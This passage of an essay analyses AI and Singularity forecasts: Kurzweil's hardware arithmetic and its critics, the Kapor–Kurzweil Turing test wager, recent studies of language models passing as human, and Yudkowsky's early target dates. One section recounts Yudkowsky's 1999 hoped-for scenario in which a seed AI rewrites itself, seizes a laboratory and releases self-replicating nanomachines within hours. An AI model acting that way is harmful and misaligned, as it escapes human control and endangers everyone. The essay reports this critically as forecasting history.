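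| 2 years | 2092 | 2072 |

Kurzweil has sometimes assumed a slower pace than his 2045 date requires. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he expected computers to become a billion times as powerful in 25 years, which is a doubling every ten months. At that pace, if $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in 2032, it would buy 10²⁶ cps in 2057.

The choice of a billion as the threshold matters less. If Kurzweil had required computers only a million times as powerful as all human brains, the Singularity would have needed ten fewer doublings. At one doubling every five months, that moves the date from 2045 to about 2041. At one every eight months, the date moves six to seven years earlier. Raising the threshold to a trillion would delay the Singularity by similar amounts. Even a threshold equal to the power of all human brains would move the date only thirteen years earlier, to 2032.

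An error in the spending estimate would also have little effect on the date. The main text puts world spending on computation in 2005 at more than $10¹¹ a year, while the appendix puts the resources already available at about a trillion dollars a year. A tenfold difference is a little over three doublings, which would shift the date by about a year and a half at the fastest pace. As with the estimates for a single brain, though, the shift is small only while the doubling time is short.

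AI Impacts objects that the threshold is arbitrary, because there is no clear reason why the Singularity, if it is a particular event, should happen when a year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as humanity. It suggests that the number might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But then 2045 would be the latest year to expect the Singularity, while Kurzweil gives it as the year itself.

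AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares a flow with a stock. He counts only the computers made in one year, although older ones would still be running. If spending is steady and computing power per dollar doubles every year, all the computers ever made have about twice the power of the latest year's production. If it doubles every five months, the older machines add about a quarter. Counting them would therefore bring the date forward by a year at most. AI Impacts likewise expects the flow and the stock to be similar in practice, as long as hardware lasts only a few years.

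A more serious objection is that Kurzweil treated computing power as if it were intelligence. He listed several advantages machines have over brains, but as AI Impacts notes, a machine can have some advantages without being better overall. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough without software, and expected progress in understanding the brain to provide the software in time.

### Modis on milestones and S-curves

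Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, reviewed the book in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005) as an editorial board member of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He called it one of the most serious publications on the subject but thought it lacked scientific rigour. He accused Kurzweil and other singularitarians of failing to verify their data or estimate their uncertainties.

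In an article in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil had claimed that the time between important events gets shorter as evolution creates more order. A graph early in the 2005 book supports this claim with milestones that get closer together from the origin of the universe to the present. Modis had collected these milestones for earlier publications.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lists problems with the timelines. Only twelve of his fifteen were independent. One contributor sent him milestones without dates, so he filled in the dates himself. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis also says that change may not have been accelerating at all. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so their lists of important events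 would cluster near the present even if change had been steady.

Modis grouped his 302 milestones into 28 clusters, assumed that the clusters were equally important, and fitted two curves to them. On the exponential curve, the next milestones as important as the internet would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and within another year the amount of change would be infinite. An S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first but then levels off, fitted slightly better. On that curve, the next two milestones would come in 2033 and 2078.

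In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. Whether a given event qualifies is debatable, but the exponential forecast has clearly failed. It implied a change as important as the internet every six days in 2022, and nobody could find that many. This weakens Kurzweil's claim that all of history shows the same acceleration. It does not refute the date of 2045, which he based on the price of computing and which is more than twenty years later than the milestones would suggest.

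Modis's argument about S-curves also applies to computing. In natural growth, he argued, the growth rate depends on how much growth has already happened and how much room is left. A population of rabbits in a fenced field multiplies quickly at first, then slows as the field fills up. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. By Modis's calculation, the two differ by 15% when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, so the quantity can still grow about sevenfold. From US oil production, Moore's law and world population, he concluded that once a trend begins to affect society seriously, it can grow at most another fourteenfold. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, Kurzweil's calculation requires a further billionfold increase.

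Kurzweil had already answered the general argument in 2001. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but expected a new technology to take over as the old one reached its limit. He said this had happened at least four times in computing, as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He accepted that matter and energy set an ultimate limit, but did not expect computing to approach it this century.

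Modis replied that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the total levelled off too. So past shifts to new technologies do not guarantee that growth can continue indefinitely.

Kurzweil's later figures show that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 11,000 since 2005, far beyond the maximum of fourteen that Modis's limit allowed. Modis's three examples were too few to establish a general ceiling, and his ceiling for computing was too low. Computing may still have a ceiling, and Kurzweil's date depends on it being at least a trillion times higher than the present level.

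### The dates in 2001, 2005 and 2024

The 2001 essay previewed the later book. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a profile from that November, said *The Singularity Is Near* was expected the following year, but it came out in 2005. The essay estimated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049. Kurzweil expected one cent to buy the power of one brain in 2037 and that of the human race in 2059.

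People were still quoting these years shortly before the book came out. *Ray Kurzweil*, an April 2004 post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, repeated all four. Someone following his forecasts then could therefore have known 2049 as the year a $1,000 computer would match humanity.

The 2005 appendix repeats the dates 2023, 2037 and 2049, even though Kurzweil had by then halved his estimate for the brain, a change that moves the dates by less than a year on his curve. But in the main text he writes that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, a milestone the appendix puts in 2049. By the appendix's formula, $1,000 buys only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps in 2045. A trillion dollars' worth of computers that year would be about 24 million times as powerful as humanity, well short of a billion. The four-year discrepancy is small for a forecast of this kind, but Kurzweil's formula does not give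 2045 exactly.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date and says the world is on schedule. He now describes the Singularity mainly as a merger between people and AI, in which virtual neurons in the cloud will extend our brains and give us millions of times the computing power biology provided. His earlier descriptions varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as saying we will multiply our intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence we have created.

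If everyone's computing power grew a millionfold, humanity's total would also grow a millionfold, which is a thousandth of the increase Kurzweil required in 2005. He has therefore kept the same year for an event that may need much less hardware, although "millions of times" is too vague for an exact comparison.

He also reports slower growth than he had predicted. When he wrote the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every 16 months over roughly eighteen years. His 2005 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023, about twenty times the increase he reports. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, he puts the increase since 1939 at 75 quadrillion times, an average doubling time of about 18 months. Growth since 2005 has been only slightly faster than that average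 and slower than the yearly doubling he saw around 2001. The new book presents the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means the doubling time is roughly constant, but the original calculation needed it to shrink.

At the pace he reports, 2045 is too early for the original milestone. A 2022 graphics card delivers about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for every $1,000. If that doubles every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second in about 2077. A trillion dollars spent on computers in one year would supply a millionfold increase for everyone in about 2064. If the world spent ten times as much, each date would be four to five years earlier.

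## Whether the software would arrive on time

Kurzweil's dates depend on somebody having written programs as capable as the human mind by the time computers are fast enough to run them. AI Impacts quotes him calling an understanding of this software "even more critical" than the hardware. He expected engineers to write it by reverse engineering the brain, working out how each part processes information and then reproducing the method in a machine.

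### Reverse engineering the brain

The argument starts with Kurzweil's report, in his 2005 book, that the resolution of brain scanners working from outside the skull doubles about every twelve months. The most common method, functional MRI, could then distinguish areas one to three millimetres across, which is much too coarse to show a single neuron. He measured resolution by volume, so going from one millimetre to a hundredth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a neuron's body, is a millionfold improvement and takes twenty doublings, until 2025. The connections between neurons are about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and showing them takes thirty doublings, until 2035.

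If ordinary scanners improved at the rate Kurzweil projected, they would show the connections between neurons too late to help build a machine that passes for human by 2029. He put more hope in nanobots, which he expected in the 2020s. These robots, the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the neurons from close by.

Kurzweil also assumed that researchers would build working models of brain regions soon after they had the data. The engineer Lloyd Watts, for example, had modelled a large part of the human auditory system in software that could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil counted good models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Databases of scans and models were doubling about once a year, so he expected a detailed understanding of every region within two decades, and effective software for human intelligence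 by the mid-2020s.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds 800 million bytes, but so much of it is repetitive that he thought it would compress to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program for Microsoft Word. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, and the growing brain repeats that pattern billions of times. A model of a whole region can be simpler than a model of one of its cells. He compared this to the pancreas, whose control of insulin is easier to describe than everything that happens inside a single pancreatic cell. The genome's size limits how much information the brain's initial design can contain, but it is a poor guide to how long scientists will need to work out what the design does, since even a short computer program can behave in ways that are hard to understand.

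Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain grows exponentially, but AI Impacts found that he never measures it in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. It is therefore unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The figures most relevant to his conclusion are his own counts of modelled brain regions, which were roughly flat. In a statement for a wager (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002), he wrote that scientists had already reverse engineered two dozen regions. If that number had doubled every year, it would have been about 190 by 2005, but the book still gives a couple of dozen. Both counts are loose, and researchers may have improved their models without finishing new regions.

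### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil made the 2002 wager with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It was the first bet in the Long Bets project, run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

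Turing had not specified how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be, so the two men had to agree on rules. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), published on Kurzweil's website, lists them. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each man and a third who holds a middle position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each foil and two hours with the computer, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The foils and the computer all try to seem human and may lie about their lives.

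The computer then has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

Even a machine indistinguishable from a person would fail some of these trials by bad luck, because it would be as likely as each of the foils to rank near the bottom. A session has at least three trials, but the rules set no number that the computer must pass. They exclude judges who enhance their intelligence with machines, including external computers. The committee can hold sessions early, and the final one is due in 2029.

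Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a judge may ask about anything in human experience, including art, science, relationships and the links between them. He said people draw on their bodies, senses, emotions and awareness to talk about these things, and a computer has none of them. Kurzweil answered in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002) that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and he thought responding to it appropriately was the most complex thing people do, but he saw it as a brain function that engineers could reproduce. On awareness, he argued that the test measures performance, so a machine needs only to model itself and other people as well as we do, whether or not it feels anything.

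Kapor also doubted that a machine could acquire the necessary knowledge. Kurzweil expected an AI to read all human literature and millions of websites once it had mastered basic language. Kapor objected that people learn mainly from experience, and that much of what they know about sensation and emotion has never been put into words. A machine that had scanned a library might know a great deal, but a judge would expose it through what it could not know. Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact in virtual reality on the web.

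Kapor recalled the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules in narrow fields. Investment in them boomed and then collapsed, which he saw as part of a pattern of over-optimism going back to the 1950s. Kurzweil accepted the criticism of expert systems but said that future AI would rely on recognizing patterns, as the brain does. Kapor was not convinced that the brain is a computer. Scientists had once compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the computer metaphor too. He said that nobody knew, for example, how closely the brain's workings depend on hormones. Kurzweil replied that the hormone system is far simpler than the network of neurons and carries little information.

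Kurzweil thought the test was harder for a machine than for a person, because the machine has to invent a human life story and keep it consistent for hours. He therefore believed that a machine would need fully human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed test, and that no set of tricks would be enough.

### Allen, Aaronson and the replies

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that the software needed for human-level AI could come only from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or engineering an equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to progress far faster.

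Allen and Greaves called the obstacle a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study reveals more variation. They thought detailed scans would not solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy because the diagram doesn't explain how the parts work together. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but *Existential risk from AI* quotes their view that it would be "a very long time coming".

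This argument is against the premise that understanding keeps pace with the data, not against Kurzweil's figures for scanners. A simple model shows how much the timeline depends on that premise. Suppose that scientists' tools double in power every year, but each brain region takes twice as much work to understand as the one before. Scientists will then understand only one more region a year, however long the tools keep improving exponentially. If each region takes just 10% more work than the last, they will understand about seven a year. Starting from the couple of dozen that Kurzweil counted in 2005, they would finish 300 regions in about 2043. If every region takes the same amount of work, they will finish within a few years. Nobody had measured how quickly the work gets harder. AI Impacts likewise concludes that settling the disagreement would take better measures of progress in neuroscience,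 and of how much that progress helps with building software.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book, even though the title of Allen's essay played on the book's. The complaint is fair, because the book does respond to the complexity brake, arguing that the genome is compact and that brain regions are simpler than their cells. But both arguments concern how complicated the brain is, and neither estimates how fast scientists will come to understand it.

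Other readers thought Allen was wrong to demand understanding at all. The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets us simulate systems we do not understand. This is an odd defence of Kurzweil, who had considered copying a brain without understanding it and judged this unlikely to work in practice. Someone has to know which details matter before deciding what to scan. By his estimate, copying every detail that might matter would also take about a thousand times as much computing power and would have to wait until the 2030s.

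A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* made the stronger objection that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, which a singularity might not require. Allen had given the example of a program that can infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that by the time AI could do that, "Strong AI" (roughly, human-level AI) would not be far off.

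The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had rejected the forecast on broader grounds in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He shared much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook, but not his optimism about technology. He would have granted rights to machines that asked for them with enough originality and wit. Hanson quotes the central passage in *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Instead of Kurzweil's exponential curves, Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" in a world he considered mostly foolish, spiteful and greedy. He joked that a Singularity, if one came, would suffer from constant breakdowns and bad customer service.

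Aaronson criticizes the assumption behind all Kurzweil's premises, that progress follows smooth curves whatever people do. His criticism is a useful warning, but it gives no reason to expect any particular delay. One reader complained that Aaronson had put human-equivalent AI centuries or even millennia away without justification. Kurzweil's curves for brain science may have been weak evidence, but they were at least specific enough to check.

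### What engineers built instead

The programs that now hold convincing conversations are large language models. Engineers make them by training a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, not by combining models of several hundred brain regions. They usually then train the network further on examples and human ratings.

Neuroscience did contribute to artificial neural networks, which go back to a simplified mathematical model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. But engineers train today's networks with backpropagation, which starts from the network's errors and works backwards to adjust its connections. Kurzweil's book describes backpropagation as unrealistic for a biological brain, because real neurons do not seem to have the backward connections it needs.

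Kurzweil's own work on speech recognition was closer to what happened than his plan to copy the brain. One of his companies exposed a self-organizing program to thousands of hours of recorded speech and corrected its errors until it recognized words well, without anyone having to understand how people do it. Language models apply much the same approach to far more data. Kurzweil was also right that machines would learn by reading a large part of what people have written, though he expected this to happen after engineers had copied the brain's methods.

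The brain project is far behind his schedule. No nanobot has scanned a living human brain, and nobody had built a working model of all its regions by the mid-2020s. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram would not show how the parts work together, which is the question Allen and Greaves raised about the bird.

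### Turing tests of language models

In 2014, contest organizers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim his winnings. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) has since reported two much more careful experiments, both randomized and preregistered, on separate groups of people. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is not significantly different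 from chance. Of the two baselines, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, 23% of the time.

A perfect imitation of a person would be picked as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time, so participants were looking for the wrong signs of humanity, and the model displayed those signs more often than the real people did. ELIZA, which merely rearranges the user's words, was picked over a real person almost a quarter of the time, so five minutes is too short to rule out the tricks that Kurzweil had in mind.

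*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar test in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. At the end of 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, and the model met the criterion for passing that the researchers had set in advance. The 178 assessments that the judges gave during the games were wrong slightly more often than right. With only 36 games, though, the result is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between right and wrong final verdicts, calculated from the published figures, runs from 30 percentage points more wrong to 36 points more right. The judges had no obvious advantage, but the test could have missed a moderate one.

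Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that none of the studies claiming a pass had followed Turing's instructions precisely, and they call those claims premature. When they ran his three-player game as closely to the original as they could, only one participant mistook the language model for a person. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the model's failure may be due to its age as well as to the stricter rules.

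The wager's test is stricter still, mainly because it is longer. Judges get two hours with each candidate, while participants in Jones and Bergen's tests had five minutes to question both partners at once. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new, or catch a contradiction in its life story. The committee can also choose judges who know the usual signs of a language model. The voting rule is comparatively easy to satisfy. A computer that fooled each judge independently 73% of the time would fool at least two of the three in about 82% of trials. But no published result indicates that GPT-4.5 could sustain that rate for two hours, and the computer would still have to pass the ranking test.

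The wager's page on Long Bets lists no winner. The prediction website Metaculus has a question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The 524 people who had answered it by September 2025 together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question about when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, the median answer was April 2029, only months before the bet's deadline. The forecasters' range ran from September 2026 to December 2033.

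### Which objections survive

Allen's complexity brake has held up well as a claim about neuroscience. Scanning improved and researchers collected more data, but they did not produce a working account of the whole brain on Kurzweil's schedule. For his conclusion about AI, Allen also had to rule out software that engineers build from scratch, and the progress in AI came from that kind of software. Language models easily infer that a tightrope walker has good balance, so his example no longer shows a limit of AI. His prediction that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045 could still come true, but slow progress in neuroscience is no longer a good reason to believe it.

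Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge has held up less well. Language models learned mainly from text, which he thought would leave out most of what people know from experience, yet they can pass for human in a five-minute conversation with an ordinary judge. Either people have written down more of that experience than he supposed, or a machine can reconstruct enough of it from what they did write. A skilled judge might still expose the gaps in a machine's knowledge over two hours, and the bet depends on this. Aaronson's essay is harder to assess, because general pessimism about technology is compatible with almost any single success. If he did mean centuries, a machine that passes for human in short conversations only 17 years later counts against him, though less than a human-level AI would.

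Kurzweil may therefore win a bet on the Turing test even though he was wrong about how a machine would pass it. He may have been lucky, or the explanation may be Moravec's, that programs improve when researchers can afford more powerful computers. Cheaper computing let engineers train larger networks on more text and discover by experiment what worked, without first understanding the brain. This supports forecasts based on the growth of computing power, but it weakens the case for using the brain's computing power as the threshold, because a program that works differently from a brain might need far less or far more.

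## The Singularity Institute's own target dates

Between 1999 and 2002, Yudkowsky gave target years for superhuman AI that were partly predictions and partly plans, because he intended to build the first such AI himself. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil were forecasting the results of other people's work.

A target date is a choice, and whoever sets it need not think it likely to be met. A builder may aim to finish a house by June while privately expecting August, because aiming for June makes him order the roof tiles sooner. If the house is unfinished in July, he has missed his target but has not made a false prediction. A target does imply that the date is possible, since nobody has a reason to aim for an impossible one.

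Yudkowsky drew this distinction himself in a 2001 version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, writing that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to be 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute hoped to finish in about 2008. Nobody provided that funding, so his conditional forecast was never tested, although the writer Kevin Kelly later listed 2005 as his prediction.

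### 2020 without him, 2005 with him

Like other forecasters, Yudkowsky began by extrapolating the growth of hardware, and he added a simple model of machines that design faster machines. According to AI Impacts, the 1996 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote at seventeen, contains a calculation that points to 2021.

On 1 September 1999, someone on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky, then nineteen, where his figure of 2020 came from. He replied that he thought AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had published the first version of a design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998, but the Singularity Institute did not exist until July 2000.

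In October, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a far more precise hoped-for date in *The next 100 months*, which described hour by hour how he wanted the Singularity to happen. Little happens until 2007. By then, the Singularity Institute has started a custom in which people donate all the planet's spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The Institute asks for the January donation and announces, in deliberately dull language, that it is testing an AI. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. on the US east coast, it begins rewriting itself wholesale. An hour later it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by 11 a.m. microscopic machines are copying themselves throughout the atmosphere. The Singularity occurs at 2 p.m., before anyone has had time to panic.

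He called this his hoped-for timeline, so we can't infer from it when he thought a seed AI was likely. The title of the discussion may have influenced his choice of year, since a hundred months from October 1999 ended in February 2008. In the scenario, five hours pass between the breakthrough and the end, which shows how fast he thought events could move once a program could rewrite itself.

A reader pointed out that a press release from the Singularity Institute could hardly avoid the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky agreed, and admitted that working quietly had a larger problem, since a project nobody has heard of does not get resources. He leaned towards recruiting supporters openly, because opponents would panic anyway.

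### The race against nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set the target at 2010, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky posted the first full version on 1 January 2000. He explained that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting AI working before more destructive technologies arrived, and "not the most likely date".

He most feared molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. He expected its invention to lead quickly to a war fought with nuclear or nanotechnological weapons, with a significant chance of killing everyone. To work out how long he had, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the "current rate, no Singularity" (CRNS), meaning that the world continues at its present pace and none of the other technologies on the list has come into play. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind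 to a computer, at 2040.

On these numbers, AI would come ten years too late to prevent a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky thought that money and talent could close that gap, because AI was comparatively easy to speed up, but that the thirty-year gap for uploading was hopeless. He therefore reached the 2010 target by subtracting the ten-year gap, not by adding up how long each piece of the programming would take. If nanotechnology moved faster still, he thought a 2005 target was possible but very tenuous.

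He also first estimated a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. If the remaining 35% is split equally between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had about a one in six chance of arriving before 2007, so a seed AI in 2005 would very likely come first. But recent breakthroughs and new investment had persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. A seed AI finished in 2010 would then have no better than even odds of coming first, which explains why he wanted so badly to finish by 2005.

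Yudkowsky called his method "navigation", the art of choosing between futures instead of predicting one. Each action makes some futures more likely and others less, so

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action × value of the future).

In his example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, while another leads to nanowar with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. If all other outcomes have zero value, the second action is better whenever nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He had never done this arithmetic with real numbers, but he concluded from it that what matters is how far an action shifts the probabilities. A target can therefore be worth pursuing even when success is improbable. For example, raising the chance of an AI by 2010 from 1% to 5% would be well worth a career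 if the alternative was extinction.

The rule is reasonable, but his conclusion depended on the nanotechnology forecast, which failed. Its 95% range ended in 2020 without the atom-by-atom manufacturing he had in mind, let alone a war fought with it, so the deadline that justified the 2010 target did not exist. Hurrying AI also leaves less time to make it safe. He barely considered this in 2000, when he wrote that humanity could not be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

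The plan called for an effort on the scale of the early web. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, businesses would use it to help their programmers find bugs, and the resulting industry would improve it much faster than any single laboratory could. Finally, a dedicated project would run the seed AI on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky guessed that the work could begin with about $100,000 but would need $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years. This would pay for two full-time programmers, who he admitted were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. He hoped that early progress would attract more money.

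### Why the date moved forward in 2001

In January 2001 a list member named Jim Fehlinger remarked that Yudkowsky's date kept getting closer. Fehlinger remembered it as 2035, when he would be 83, then a more comfortable 2025, and now 2008, before he would have retired or paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky replied that Fehlinger shouldn't count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed to him ridiculously late. He gave four reasons for the change.

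His main reason was that he had found an easier way to build the AI. He used to picture the whole human race networking its computers to run a program that combined everyone's expertise. Now he said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary personal computers. Nobody else could check this, since the only test was to build the program. Yudkowsky has since written on his website that he no longer thinks his 2002 theory of intelligence is useful for building an AI from scratch.

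He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence in half a second. Yudkowsky concluded that it uses most of its parallel power to do in one step what a faster machine could do in several. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also take massive parallel hardware. Personal computers in 2001 ran at around a billion cycles a second, so they would not need to work that way.

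A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings of computing power, and a factor of 10,000 is about thirteen. The hardware therefore arrives ten to thirteen years sooner if computing power doubles every year, or fifteen to twenty years sooner if it doubles every eighteen months. The change from 2025 to 2008 is seventeen years, so this argument could account for most or all of it for someone who dated AI by hardware.

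The argument works for some tasks. A machine that has to multiply any two four-digit numbers in one step needs something like a table of 100 million answers, while a machine with time for a few dozen steps can use long multiplication. But much of the brain's work, such as vision, involves performing similar operations at a great many points of an image, and a serial computer still has to do every one of them. Yudkowsky's factor of 10,000 was a guess about how much of the brain's work is wasteful, and he offered no measurement to support it. The factor also does not apply to every estimate of the brain. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second already assumed efficient programs, so it included savings of this kind. Dividing it by another 10,000 gives 10¹⁰ instructions per second, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's plan for a small cluster needed and what a handful of good personal computers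 could supply in 2001.

Yudkowsky's third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced far faster than he expected. Cognitive science, commercial AI and interest in the Singularity had also exceeded his expectations, but by less. Faster nanotechnology could bring the Singularity forward by supplying better computers. But in his plan it was also the danger he had to outpace, so it gave him a reason to want AI early, whether or not that had become more likely.

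The last reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question he was answering. He had been asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting a state pension, and now he asked when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone who expects the Singularity between 2005 and 2020 would answer the first question with 2020, the latest year worth considering, and the second with 2005. The date can therefore move by fifteen years without any change in what the person believes about AI.

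Over these fifteen months his ideas about how to build a seed AI changed a great deal, but the date hardly moved:

| Stated | Year | Computer | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 2008 | All the spare capacity on Earth, for a day | The Singularity Institute |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Rented supercomputers | A worldwide AI industry |
| January 2001 | 2008, or as late as 2020 | A cluster of personal computers | Yudkowsky himself |

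He kept the same target dates when his plan changed from a worldwide industry to one man and a room full of computers. Dates calculated from the remaining work should have changed too, but his came from the nanotechnology deadline and his own hopes.

The plan of 2000 treated 2010 as a target and explicitly not as the most likely date. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's record, quotes a statement from 2001 that the Institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". This was presented as a best guess that depended heavily on funding, but it was still a forecast, and the years now considered most likely were the ones Yudkowsky had originally chosen because he needed them.

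A year later a list member asked whether anything had changed. He thought he remembered a prediction of 2006, and he had found a range of 2008 to 2025 in the archives, although Yudkowsky had dismissed 2025 in his answer to Fehlinger. Yudkowsky did not recall the prediction but said that his estimate as of 22 January 2002 was between 2005 and 2020, and more likely between 2008 and 2015.

He later explained that he had made this range by starting from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. This is better than giving a single year, but it protects only against small mistakes. If he had misjudged how hard the problem was, both ends would be wrong together, and the whole range did pass without a Singularity.

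### What Friendly AI changed

All these dates were for the arrival of superhuman AI. In the 1990s Yudkowsky saw little need for a separate date for safe AI. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, his September 1998 post, recalls that when he first took up the subject he had been sure that "the Powers" (future superhuman minds) "will be ethical". Anyone who believes that will want such minds to arrive as soon as possible.

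Yudkowsky's view changed in the Institute's first years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) treats the creation of a superhuman mind and whether that mind will benefit the world as separate questions. In a December 2004 post to SL4, a singularitarian mailing list, Yudkowsky traced his earlier mistake to his upbringing. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had predisposed him to assume that intelligence would make an AI good too.

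By 2004 the Institute was describing its plans without a target year. Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice*, its first bulletin, that the Institute's framework for designing a seed AI was nearly complete but that much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. The Institute's policy was not to start a project that could threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proven that the net result would be good for everyone. Nobody could say how long that proof, and therefore the start of the project, would take.

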